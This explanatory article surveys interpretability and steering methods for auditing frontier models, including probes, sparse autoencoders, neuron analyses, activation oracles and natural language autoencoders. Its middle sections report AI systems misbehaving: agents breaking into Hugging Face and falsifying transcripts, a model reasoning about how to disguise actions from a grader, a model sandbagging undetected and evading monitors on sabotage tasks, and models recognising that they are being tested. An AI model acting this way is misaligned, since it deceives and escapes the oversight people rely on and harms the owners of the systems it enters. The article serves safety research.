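# How Interpretability and Steering Research Helps Developers Align Their Own Frontier Models

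## What interpretability and steering are, and where a developer uses them

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network computes between its input and its output. A large language model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, takes in text and produces more text by carrying out billions of multiplications and additions. Training, not a programmer, determined the numbers used in these calculations by adjusting them repeatedly until the outputs improved. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the resulting arithmetic does. In steering, a researcher changes some of the intermediate results while the model runs, so that the model writes something different.

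AI developers use interpretability and steering on their own frontier models, the most capable systems they have. They want to find out whether a model is aligned (whether it does what they intend, including when nobody checks) and to correct it if it isn't. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 review, lists monitoring, auditing and better control of a model's behaviour among the uses. In most safety testing, a tester still sends the model text and judges the text that comes back, including any reasoning the model writes out before its answer. Researchers call such methods black-box, while white-box methods read or alter the numbers inside the model.

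### Tokens, layers and activations

Software first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model converts each token into a list of numbers, with thousands of entries in a large model. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, usually dozens. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information between tokens, so that the list for "it" can include information about what "it" refers to. A small network then updates each token's list separately.

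A layer adds to the list it receives and does not overwrite it. If x₀ is a token's starting list and f₁ is whatever the first layer computes from it and from the lists of the tokens before it, then

x₁ = x₀ + f₁, x₂ = x₁ + f₂, x₃ = x₂ + f₃,

and so on to the top of the stack. The running total is the residual stream. Because each layer only adds, a late layer can still pick up something that an early layer put there. This way of looking at the model goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a December 2021 paper in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where the company's interpretability team publishes its work. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

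An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one token. Training fixes the model's weights, which stay the same in every conversation, but the model produces new activations for each text. The activations therefore contain whatever the model has computed about that text.

### How a concept can be a direction

Suppose a toy model computes two numbers at some layer, (4, −3) for an English sentence and (7, 1) for its French translation. Subtracting the first pair from the second gives (3, 4), an arrow of length 5, since 3² + 4² = 25. Dividing by 5 gives (0.6, 0.8), an arrow of length 1 that points the same way. This is a candidate for the model's "French" direction.

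A researcher reads the concept from any new activation by multiplying its first number by 0.6 and its second by 0.8, then adding the results. This sum, called the dot product, measures how far the activation extends along the French direction.

| Text | Activation | French score |
|---|---|---|
| English sentence | (4, −3) | 2.4 − 2.4 = 0 |
| Same sentence in French | (7, 1) | 4.2 + 0.8 = 5 |
| New text A | (1, 7) | 0.6 + 5.6 = 6.2 |
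| New text B | (8, −6) | 4.8 − 4.8 = 0 |

Text A scores as strongly French and text B as not French at all. Judging by the first number alone would give the opposite result, because it is 1 for text A and 8 for text B. Similarly, a single unit in a real network often responds to several unrelated concepts. Anthropic's researchers call this polysemanticity, and it is the main reason people look for directions instead of labeling units one at a time.

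Researchers average over many pairs of sentences because the two sentences in any one pair might differ in tone or length as well as language. Whether a given concept lies along a single direction has to be tested, but many do, well enough to be useful. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, so a model can keep a very large number of concepts distinct with only some interference between them.

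### Steering, prompting and fine-tuning

Steering uses the same direction to change the activation. Adding five times the unit-length French direction, or (3, 4), to the English activation (4, −3) gives (7, 1), the same activation the later layers would have received from the French sentence. If the direction is right, the toy model continues in French even though its input was entirely in English. Subtracting the direction removes the concept. A researcher can also cap the concept's score. Capping the French sentence's score at 2, for example, changes its activation from (7, 1) to (5.2, −1.4).

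Prompting and fine-tuning are more familiar ways to get a model to answer in French. Prompting means writing "answer in French" in the input. This also changes the activations, but only through how the model interprets the instruction, and it may do so wrongly or not follow it. Fine-tuning means training the model further on French answers. This changes the weights, so the effect persists in every later conversation, and other behaviour may change too. Steering changes neither the text nor the weights, and its effect ends when the researcher stops adding the vector. This makes it convenient for experiments, because the researcher can vary the vector alone.

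A small experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) shows what a developer can learn from such a comparison. Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, answered 100% of a set of multiple-choice questions correctly. When the researchers put a harmful framing around the questions, its accuracy fell to 48.1%. They then steered against one feature associated with refusal, and accuracy rose to 93%. A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to a nameable concept. So the model still had the answers, but something related to refusal was keeping it from giving them. A developer could not have learned this from the wrong answers alone. Anthropic asks readers to treat these posts like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

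### From pretraining to the investigation of an incident

A model is first pretrained to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Researchers can compare checkpoints saved during pretraining to see when a concept or tendency first forms in the model.

Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. At this stage, internal methods can show whether the model is trying to do the task or only to get a high score.

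Before releasing a model, developers audit it for hidden or unintended behaviour. White-box tools can reveal thoughts that do not appear in the model's written output. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into readable descriptions, revealed unstated awareness of being tested, according to the research round-up *AI Safety at the Frontier*. Auditors can also steer the model to suppress that awareness and check whether it still behaves well. Anthropic's researchers did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, as Google DeepMind's interpretability team recounts in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

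Once the model is deployed, the developer can use a probe (a small classifier trained on the model's activations) to monitor for signs of misuse or misbehaviour.

The last stage comes only if something goes wrong, when investigators want to know what led the model to act as it did. Google DeepMind's team lists answering this kind of question among the main ways interpretability could help. Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that such investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which part of the context drove its decision.

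### What a developer has that outsiders lack

All of this requires the weights, because nobody can compute activations without them. Developers of closed models keep the weights private, so an outside researcher with an ordinary account can only send text and get text back. These developers have also been guarding the weights more closely. OpenAI added encryption and stricter access controls to the checkpoints (saved copies) of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card is a developer's published report on a model's capabilities and safety tests.

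Some companies release their models' weights, which lets anyone read and steer the activations. But they seldom also release the training data and the checkpoints saved during training. A developer usually has both, so it can use the checkpoints to find when a behaviour appeared and search the data for the examples that taught it. Without them, an outsider who finds a suspicious direction in a finished model can't trace it back through training in this way.

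A developer can also lose access to its own model. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They had about 1,300 transcripts but could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers could not either (Henry, 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*).

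### Why outputs and written reasoning may not suffice

The same output can have different causes. A model that declines to cheat in a test may be disposed not to cheat, or it may have recognised that it was being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that they were being evaluated than any other recent Claude model did, and that Anthropic concedes this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

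Developers can monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. OpenAI built a suite of 13 evaluations in 24 environments and found that monitoring this reasoning works far better than monitoring outputs alone. But a model may not write down everything that matters. According to the wiki entry *Claude Mythos Preview*, Anthropic's system card for that April 2026 model describes a small number of training episodes in which the model reasoned internally about how a grader would score its work. In one of them, it reasoned about how to disguise certain actions from the grader. None of this reasoning appeared in its scratchpad.

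The system that produces a transcript can also tamper with it. METR judged that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale, and could not rule out better attempts that it had missed. *AI Safety at the Frontier* also reports that training data describing chain-of-thought monitors leads models to evade them.

Henry concludes that testing fails on a model that behaves differently when observed, but that reading what the model computes might still work. But the Google DeepMind team wrote in the same 2025 post that most existing interpretability techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", meaning those of large models acting over long periods in complicated environments. White-box methods have an advantage in principle, but how much of it each method delivers has to be checked separately.

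### Evidence that more reasoning goes unwritten

Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect what a model is doing by reading its reasoning, while controllability is how well the model can shape that reasoning when instructed to. Low controllability is reassuring because a model that cannot control its chain of thought will have trouble hiding what it is doing from a monitor. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI introduced a test of controllability, CoT-Control, and found that reasoning models struggled with it.

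GPT-6 Astra has a controllability score of 60.9%, up from 16.1% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the news site Forkast, which took the figures from the system card. The rise is a setback for anyone who relies on reading the model's reasoning, although Forkast presented it as an improvement.

Monitorability fell over the same step. The system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports a "substantial decrease" compared with previous models. It also reports "significantly lower full-context monitorability" than Sol at most output lengths. Comparing by length makes sense because a model that writes more gives a monitor more to read. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives no percentage for the drop, but reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. When OpenAI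 pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors on certain sabotage tasks.

These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade, so they show that it can evade but give little evidence of whether it is inclined to. OpenAI also found no sign of steganography, which means hiding a message inside innocent-looking text, and infers that the risk may be mostly confined to tasks that need little reasoning. Overall, it reports, Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol and drew roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks. But if the flags depend even partly on reading the chain of thought, a model that leaves more incriminating material out of it will get fewer flags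 even if it behaves no better.

Sources disagree about the cause of the loss of monitorability. Astra uses recurrent depth, which runs activations through the same layers repeatedly so that the model can do more computation between one written token and the next. Forkast connects this design with less legible reasoning. OpenAI maintains that the loss is mostly or entirely unrelated to the design. The LessWrong commentary *GPT-6 Astra* reports OpenAI's claim but doubts it. Astra is also no longer the newest model. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* notes that GPT-6.2 versions of Astra and Sol were out by 19 November 2026.

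Anthropic's evidence concerns a different ability, solving problems without verbalising the reasoning in the chain of thought. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are one underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Lindsey writes that Mythos 5.2 is "much more capable" of such unverbalised problem-solving than previous Claude models. He gives no figure, but refers to section 6.6.4.10 of the system card. Going by the section numbers in Mowshowitz's review of the card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the result is in the part on evasive abilities, next to the test of chain-of-thought controllability.

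A model that solves a multi-step problem has to work through the steps in its written reasoning, its activations, or both. The more steps it can take in its activations alone, the less a monitor can count on seeing them in the text, even if the model isn't trying to hide anything. A model with this ability may still write out its reasoning most of the time.

Both companies conclude that they need methods that go beyond the written reasoning. Lindsey argues that the trend makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy white-box monitoring. OpenAI says auditing techniques "beyond examining the model's chain of thought" are important, but doesn't name any. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) sets out three approaches that judge a model by what it does and writes: fixed evaluations, observation of models in training and real use, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour.

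## Finding concepts in a model's activations

The French direction in the toy example came from subtracting one activation from another. In a real model, researchers look for concepts in three main ways. They train a small classifier on labelled examples, train a second network to split activations into features without labels, or study the model's neurons one at a time. A classifier finds only concepts that someone thought to look for. That is enough for a developer who wants to catch questions about nerve agents, but not for one who suspects a fault in the model without knowing what it is.

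### Linear probes

A linear probe takes in one activation and gives the probability that a concept is present. For an activation x = (x₁, …, xₙ),

p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b), with σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ).

The weights w₁ to wₙ define a direction, so the weighted sum is the same dot product as before. The constant b shifts the threshold, and the sigmoid function σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. With the French weights (0.6, 0.8) and b = −2.5, the French sentence at (7, 1) gives 2.5 before the sigmoid and a probability of 0.92 after it. The English sentence at (4, −3) gives −2.5 and 0.08.

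To train a probe, a researcher collects texts with and without the concept, labels them, runs the model on them and saves the activations from a chosen layer. An optimiser then adjusts w and b to make the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The model itself doesn't change. A cruder method is to average the activations for many texts about, say, cats, which gives a "cat" direction without an optimiser. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) calls linear probing "the dumbest possible technique". It also takes very little compute to run, and Anthropic already uses probes as guardrails on its models, according to Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* (2026).

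A probe may learn the wrong concept, because it can pick up anything that separates the two sets of examples. Suppose the English sentence in the toy model is about football, and (0.8, −0.6) is the model's football direction. Then (4, −3) is 5 units of football and no French, while the translation at (7, 1) is 5 units of each. A careless researcher trains a probe on French texts that all happen to be about football, at (7, 1), and on English texts about other things, at (0, 0). A probe that uses the direction between them, (0.99, 0.14), makes no mistakes on the training data. But it can't tell an English text about football, at (4, −3), from a French text about something else, at (3, 4), because both score about 3.5.

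This happens easily with the concepts that matter for alignment. To build a deception probe, a researcher might collect transcripts in which the model lies on instruction, and honest transcripts without that instruction. A probe could then score very well by detecting the instruction instead of the deception. The researcher can check for this by testing the probe on data where only one of the two is present, such as lies that nobody asked for, but such data is much harder to collect. Even if the probe passes, the result shows only that the activation contains the information. To find out whether the model uses it, the researcher has to change the activation along the probe's direction and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

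### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels and no concept chosen in advance. It is a small network with two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a long list of feature strengths z, and the decoder tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, so x̂ is a sum of directions, each multiplied by its strength. Training minimises

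L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which discourages having many features active at once, and λ sets its weight. The decoder's directions have to stay at a fixed length, because otherwise the network could shrink the penalty by making every strength tiny and every direction long. There are usually many more features than numbers in the activation. Some newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the strongest few features.

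Take a toy SAE with three features: French at (0.6, 0.8), football at (0.8, −0.6) and poetry at (−1, 0). Its encoder uses the same directions and has no biases. For the French football sentence at (7, 1), the encoder computes 5, 5 and −7, and ReLU turns the −7 into 0. The decoder then adds 5 × (0.6, 0.8) to 5 × (0.8, −0.6) and gets (7, 1) back. With λ = 0.1, the loss compares with two alternatives like this:

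| Active features | Rebuilt activation | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French 5, football 5 | (7, 1) | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| French 5 only | (3, 4) | 25 | 0.5 | 25.5 |
| One merged "French football" feature, 7.07 | (7, 1) | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Dropping football ruins the reconstruction, so training keeps it. But the loss is lowest in the last row, where the dictionary has a single feature for French texts about football. People would rather have the two general concepts. A small dictionary has too few features to give every such combination its own, but a large one often has enough. So the features an SAE finds depend on its size and penalty as well as on the model.

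### How features get their names

An SAE produces a numbered list of directions with no names. To name a feature, researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages where the feature is strongest and ask a language model what they have in common. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) prints the full prompt for this step. The prompt calls for a label that is specific but still fits most of the examples. It also includes a note that some features respond to a few particular words and others to nearly every word of a sentence on some theme.

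Feature labels can be unreliable. On Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing the internals of open-weight models, feature 26037 of one SAE for Llama 3.1 8B has two automatic labels, "Science articles" and one about cellular signalling in growth and disease. An auditor searching the labels for biology would miss this feature if it had only the first. The passages that activate a feature most strongly can also mislead, because the feature may respond weakly to a lot of unrelated text. Astral Codex Ten describes how a feature that researchers took to mean "God" might turn out to respond to anything vaguely religious or awe-inspiring, and sometimes to text with no logical connection at all.

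*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) objects that an SAE feature has no noise floor, meaning no measured level below which its activity counts as chance, and that testing whether a feature causes anything requires a separate steering experiment. A more basic doubt is whether any catalogue of features, however large, could completely describe a model. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* traces the hope for such a catalogue to the assumption that a model's whole computation consists of basic units that can be named.

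### Google DeepMind's negative results

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, which compared SAEs with linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, a task a developer might need to do in practice. The team trained probes on the activations of a Gemma model (Google's open-weight family) and tested them on new prompts, including some of a different kind from the training data.

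Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect both on prompts similar to the training data and on unfamiliar ones. A probe limited to one SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 features, the SAE probes fitted it and did well on similar prompts, but they did clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Retraining the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations, and these generalised worse than probes on the original activations. So the SAE had lost some of the information about harmful intent, and choosing better features could not recover it.

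The team acknowledged that the comparison slightly favoured the probes. SAE features had helped the researchers find misleading correlations in their dataset, which they then removed. Otherwise, the linear probes might have learned those correlations. Other researchers reached a similar result in the same year on a much wider set of tasks. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) cites their finding that SAEs did not beat standard logistic regression, the linear probe described above, across 113 yes-or-no classification tasks.

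Google DeepMind's team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority but kept SAEs as a tool. SAEs are still useful when researchers don't yet know what to label, such as when they are finding out what is in a dataset or forming a first guess about why a model did something strange. OpenAI's researchers also use them this way. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes picking out the features that changed most between two versions of a model after a bad round of fine-tuning.

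Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), released in December by the same team, provides SAEs for every layer of every Gemma 3 model, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It also includes transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to reproduce what one part of a layer computes, so that researchers can trace how features produce other features. Researchers had used the first Gemma Scope to study hallucination and to uncover secret information stored in a model. The second adds tools for the chat versions of Gemma 3, for studying jailbreaks, refusals and whether the models' written reasoning is faithful. To make the release, the team stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters in total. Each new model needs its own SAEs, which is a drawback for developers given the scale of this effort.

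### Why researchers gave up on single neurons

Neurons need no second network at all. In a layer of a transformer, the small network that updates each token's list is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, and its neurons are its intermediate units. In the design common in current models, a neuron computes

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

and the layer adds a·w to the residual stream. Training fixes the three directions g, u and w. The SiLU function stays close to zero when its input is well below zero, so g works as a gate that decides whether the neuron does much at all. When the gate is open, the sign of u·x determines whether the neuron adds its output direction w or subtracts it. A neuron can therefore do two different jobs, one for each sign. Researchers call these its poles.

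The obstacle was polysemanticity, in which a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Another, in a small language model, responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that each concept in Claude is also spread across many neurons.

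The usual explanation for this polysemanticity was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting the concepts overlap. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* (2023) gives an example in which two neurons hold five concepts. In one version, the concepts are arrows of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle, with "apple" next to both "dog" and "heart". If only "dog" is active, it scores 1, its two neighbours score 0.31 and the other two score −0.81, so a threshold of 0.5 correctly picks out "dog". But if "dog" and "heart" are both active, each scores only 0.19, while "apple" gets 0.31 from each and scores 0.62, so the threshold picks out "apple" and misses the two active concepts.

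A network can tolerate such errors if its concepts rarely occur together, which is true of most pairs of concepts. But researchers can't make sense of either neuron in the example on its own, because each responds to several unrelated concepts. If real networks work like this, researchers have to separate the concepts before they can interpret them, and SAEs were an attempt to do so.

Polysemanticity doesn't prove superposition, though. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* imagines a researcher who knows little thermodynamics and finds a direction that tracks the entropy of a system. The examples that activate the direction would seem unrelated to that researcher, even though it represents only entropy.

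### The claim that neurons are already clean

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argues that much of the evidence for superposition came from misreadings of this kind. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability startup Goodfire, helped write the 2020 paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous. He now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that cat faces and the fronts of cars share. It also responds to fox faces and pool tables.

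He blames most of the remaining mess in InceptionV1 on weak tools and on its architecture, which overloaded the later layers. When he first studied the model, he could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer. With later improvements to the architecture, but the same model size and training data, he puts the share of interpretable neurons at 99–100%. When a neuron responds to different things, he thinks it usually started with one and came to respond to the others. His example is a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

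His most quoted figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model from Alibaba. He estimates that about 90% of its neuron poles have one main job, often with small offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

News reports compare the 90% with a 2023 OpenAI project in which Cammarata and his colleagues could interpret only 1.7% of neurons. Mowshowitz points out that the two figures aren't directly comparable. The 1.7% was for whole neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much older and smaller model. The 2023 project also judged a neuron by how well a written explanation predicted its activity, which is a harder test than having one main job. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) reports a closer comparison, in which Cammarata re-examined GPT-2 XL with current AI tools and judged that about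 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons had one main meaning. The sampling error is about 4 percentage points either way, too small to explain the rise from 1.7%. But the two studies of GPT-2 XL used different standards, and nobody knows how much of the rise comes from that difference.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, finds the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). He called the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Almost any list of things has something in common if the description can be abstract enough, and Cammarata came up with "V shape" after he knew what the neuron responded to. A description is useful when it predicts what the neuron will do on inputs that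 the person who wrote it had not seen.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran that test in Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They had AI agents experiment on neurons in a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and write a short description of each. Given only a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers then switched neurons off and replaced their strong activations with ones simulated from the descriptions, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The agents also wrote passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

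These results answer part of Nanda's criticism, since a vague description would not predict so well. But it is fairly easy to tell the passages that activate a neuron most strongly from random text, and telling them from near misses would have been a harder test. The descriptions also apply mainly to strong activations. The paper defends this by showing that weak activations have little effect, since removing the weakest 92.2% raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. But that figure is an average over ordinary text, so it could miss effects on a behaviour that matters for safety, which might occur once in a million conversations. Tigges and colleagues also grant that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

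Nanda also doubts that researchers who understand some of what a neuron does can guarantee that they understand all of it. Hindustan Times illustrates this with a hypothetical neuron that fires for pointed objects but, when it fires together with a neuron for socks, is part of a plan to take over the world. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons with two poles each, or about 3.3 million poles, so the unexplained 2–4% amounts to between 65,000 and 130,000. A developer can accept that many gaps when monitoring for a known problem, but not when certifying that a model has no hidden goal.

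### Putting neurons to work

Two studies from the Anthropic Fellows Program, which supports researchers' projects, avoid the argument about meaning by looking at what neurons output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires for a password-cracking tool and for the Gospels. Judged by its inputs, it is as polysemantic as the cat-and-car neuron. But it adds the name "John" in both cases, because the tool is John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel is John.

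The automated description of when this neuron activates doesn't mention John. It comes from a database of descriptions that Choi, Huang and colleagues made for every neuron in that model (*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, 2024). Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled. This is a narrower claim than Cammarata's, because a neuron could still add one concept in one context and an unrelated one in another.

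The companion study, Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (November 2026), tests whether neurons are useful for safety work. The researchers chose neurons by reading the passages that activate them, their automatic descriptions and the words their outputs promote. Sometimes a Claude agent chose them instead. As detectors of harmful text, the neurons generally beat keyword search and similarity search but usually lost to classifiers trained on labelled examples. This fits Google DeepMind's result. A trained probe is hard to beat if a developer has good labels, but a neuron is available as soon as somebody thinks of the concept.

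Steering with the neurons' output directions changed behaviour about as well as trained methods did. These directions also helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in fine-tuned models. Shone and Dunlap took models that researchers had deliberately given a fault and compared each neuron with its counterpart in the original model. Some of the models had backdoors, which are behaviours that a trigger phrase sets off. Others had become broadly misaligned after narrow training, or had picked up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. The method works because fine-tuning largely reuses the neurons' existing functions. An SAE would need extra care because it learned its dictionary on one version of the model and may not fit the next.

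The same study looked at "unlearning", in which a developer trains a model to forget dangerous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the unlearning methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it.

Work outside Anthropic and Goodfire has produced similar results. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features for tracing a model's computations. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* tested how well classifiers could detect concepts from a few neurons or from a few transcoder features. Neurons matched or beat transcoder features in all eight models tested, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, except at detecting bigrams (particular pairs of neighbouring tokens), where neurons still scored 0.988 out of 1. The paper warns against reading too much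 into these scores, because a classifier can do well even when no single neuron or feature represents the concept.

### Production models and open-weight models

Of these methods, probes have gone furthest in practical use, because Anthropic runs them on the models it serves to customers. Developers have also applied SAEs to production models, mostly for research. In 2024, Anthropic extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its current products, and the refusal feature in the Claude 3.5 Haiku experiment is a later example. Google DeepMind's negative results and both Gemma Scope releases concern its open-weight Gemma models, not its flagship, Gemini.

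The new case for neurons is based almost entirely on open-weight models, so anyone can check it. Goodfire's figures come from Qwen, and the Fellows' come from models such as Llama. By November 2026, Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* listed 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million explanations from its users. No developer has published a comparable audit of the neurons in its own closed flagship model. Size is unlikely to be the obstacle, since Cammarata reports similar results in models with trillions of parameters, including the open-weight Kimi K3. But frontier models get much more reinforcement learning than most open models, and the published audits can't show how that affects their neurons.

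## Translating activations into plain language

A list of active features leaves most of the interpretation to the reader. If "French" and "football" are both active, the text could be a French match report or an English article about a French club. A written description can distinguish these cases by stating how the concepts relate. A developer can also have a language model search or summarise thousands of these descriptions.

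It is difficult to teach a model to write plain-language descriptions of activations. As *AI Safety at the Frontier* explains, supervised training needs examples where somebody already knows what the activation contains. Activation oracles learn from such examples, while natural language autoencoders (NLAs) learn mostly without them.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that takes activations as input and answers questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs by fine-tuning a copy of the model they wanted to study. The oracle's prompt contains a layer number, some placeholder tokens and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, software adds an activation v to the list h at each placeholder, scaled to the same length as h:

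h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

If h is (3, 4), with length 5, and v is (8, −6), with length 10, the software shrinks v to (4, −3), so that it also has length 5, and adds it to h to get (7, 1). This scaling lets the same oracle accept activations of very different sizes. The remaining layers then run as usual, and the oracle writes its answer.

The researchers trained the oracles on about a million examples. Some were questions about the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation), such as what tone the assistant had to use. Others were yes-or-no questions made from seven existing sets of labelled text. In the rest, which needed no labels, the oracle received up to 20 consecutive activations and had to predict up to 20 of the tokens just before or after them. Training took 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 for one with 70 billion, which is little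 compute by the standards of the field.

The main tests used models that researchers had fine-tuned to hide something. Twenty were trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it, as in the party game Taboo. Another was trained to follow encoded instructions without revealing them. The oracles had not been trained on activations from any fine-tuned model, and the secrets did not appear in plain words in the input.

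| Test | Activation oracle | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Name the secret word in Taboo | 21% | 4% (best earlier white-box method) |
| Identify the encoded instruction | 59% | 52% (best earlier white-box method) |
| Work out what narrow fine-tuning taught a model | about 2 out of 5 | about 2 out of 5 (earlier white-box method) |
| Recall facts about invented people, open-weight models | about 14% | about 5% (untrained copy) |

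In the third test, the oracle read the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations. A score of 2 meant the auditor had found the subject of the training, such as risky financial advice.

The last test addresses text inversion, in which an oracle can reconstruct the input text from the activations and answer from that, without picking up anything the model had added. The input gave only a person's name, and the model had learned the person's favourite food, sport and so on through fine-tuning, so even a perfect reconstruction of the text would not contain the answers. The oracles did read something beyond the text, then, but they were right only about one time in seven on the open-weight models and 35% of the time on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

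Making the model continue a user message that began "The secret is" was the best black-box method on all three secret-keeping tasks, and the oracles matched or beat it on only two. The oracles also give answers whether or not those answers are well supported, because nobody trained them to express uncertainty.

Other researchers report similar results. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an oracle made the same way for another Qwen model scored between 84% and 93% on unfamiliar yes-or-no tasks, where chance is 50%. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists hallucination and vagueness among the method's problems, and describes an attempt to reduce them with better training conversations and activations from several layers at once. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles with blind spots for particular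 concepts, so an oracle's failure to mention a concept is only weak evidence that the concept is absent.

### How a natural language autoencoder learns

In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), one model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. An NLA resembles an SAE, with a few paragraphs of text in place of the list of feature strengths. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026), and Slava Chalnev independently developed a very similar one.

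The describing model, or verbaliser, starts as a copy of the target model. Its prompt contains an instruction to describe a vector, with the activation inserted in place of a token's embedding. The reconstructor is another copy of the target model, cut off at the layer the activation came from. It reads the description, and a final linear step converts its last activation into an estimate of the original activation.

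Without preparation, the verbaliser writes nonsense, because a mid-layer activation is very different from the list of numbers a model starts with for a word. The researchers therefore cut off ordinary texts at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to summarise what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at that point. They trained the verbaliser to produce Opus's summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. They admit that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and that this introduces unknown biases.

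Reinforcement learning then takes over, and needs no more summaries:

1. The target model reads some text, and the researchers save an activation h.
2. The verbaliser writes a description z of h.
3. The reconstructor reads z and produces a guess ĥ.
4. The verbaliser gets a reward of −‖h − ĥ‖², which is higher the closer the guess is.
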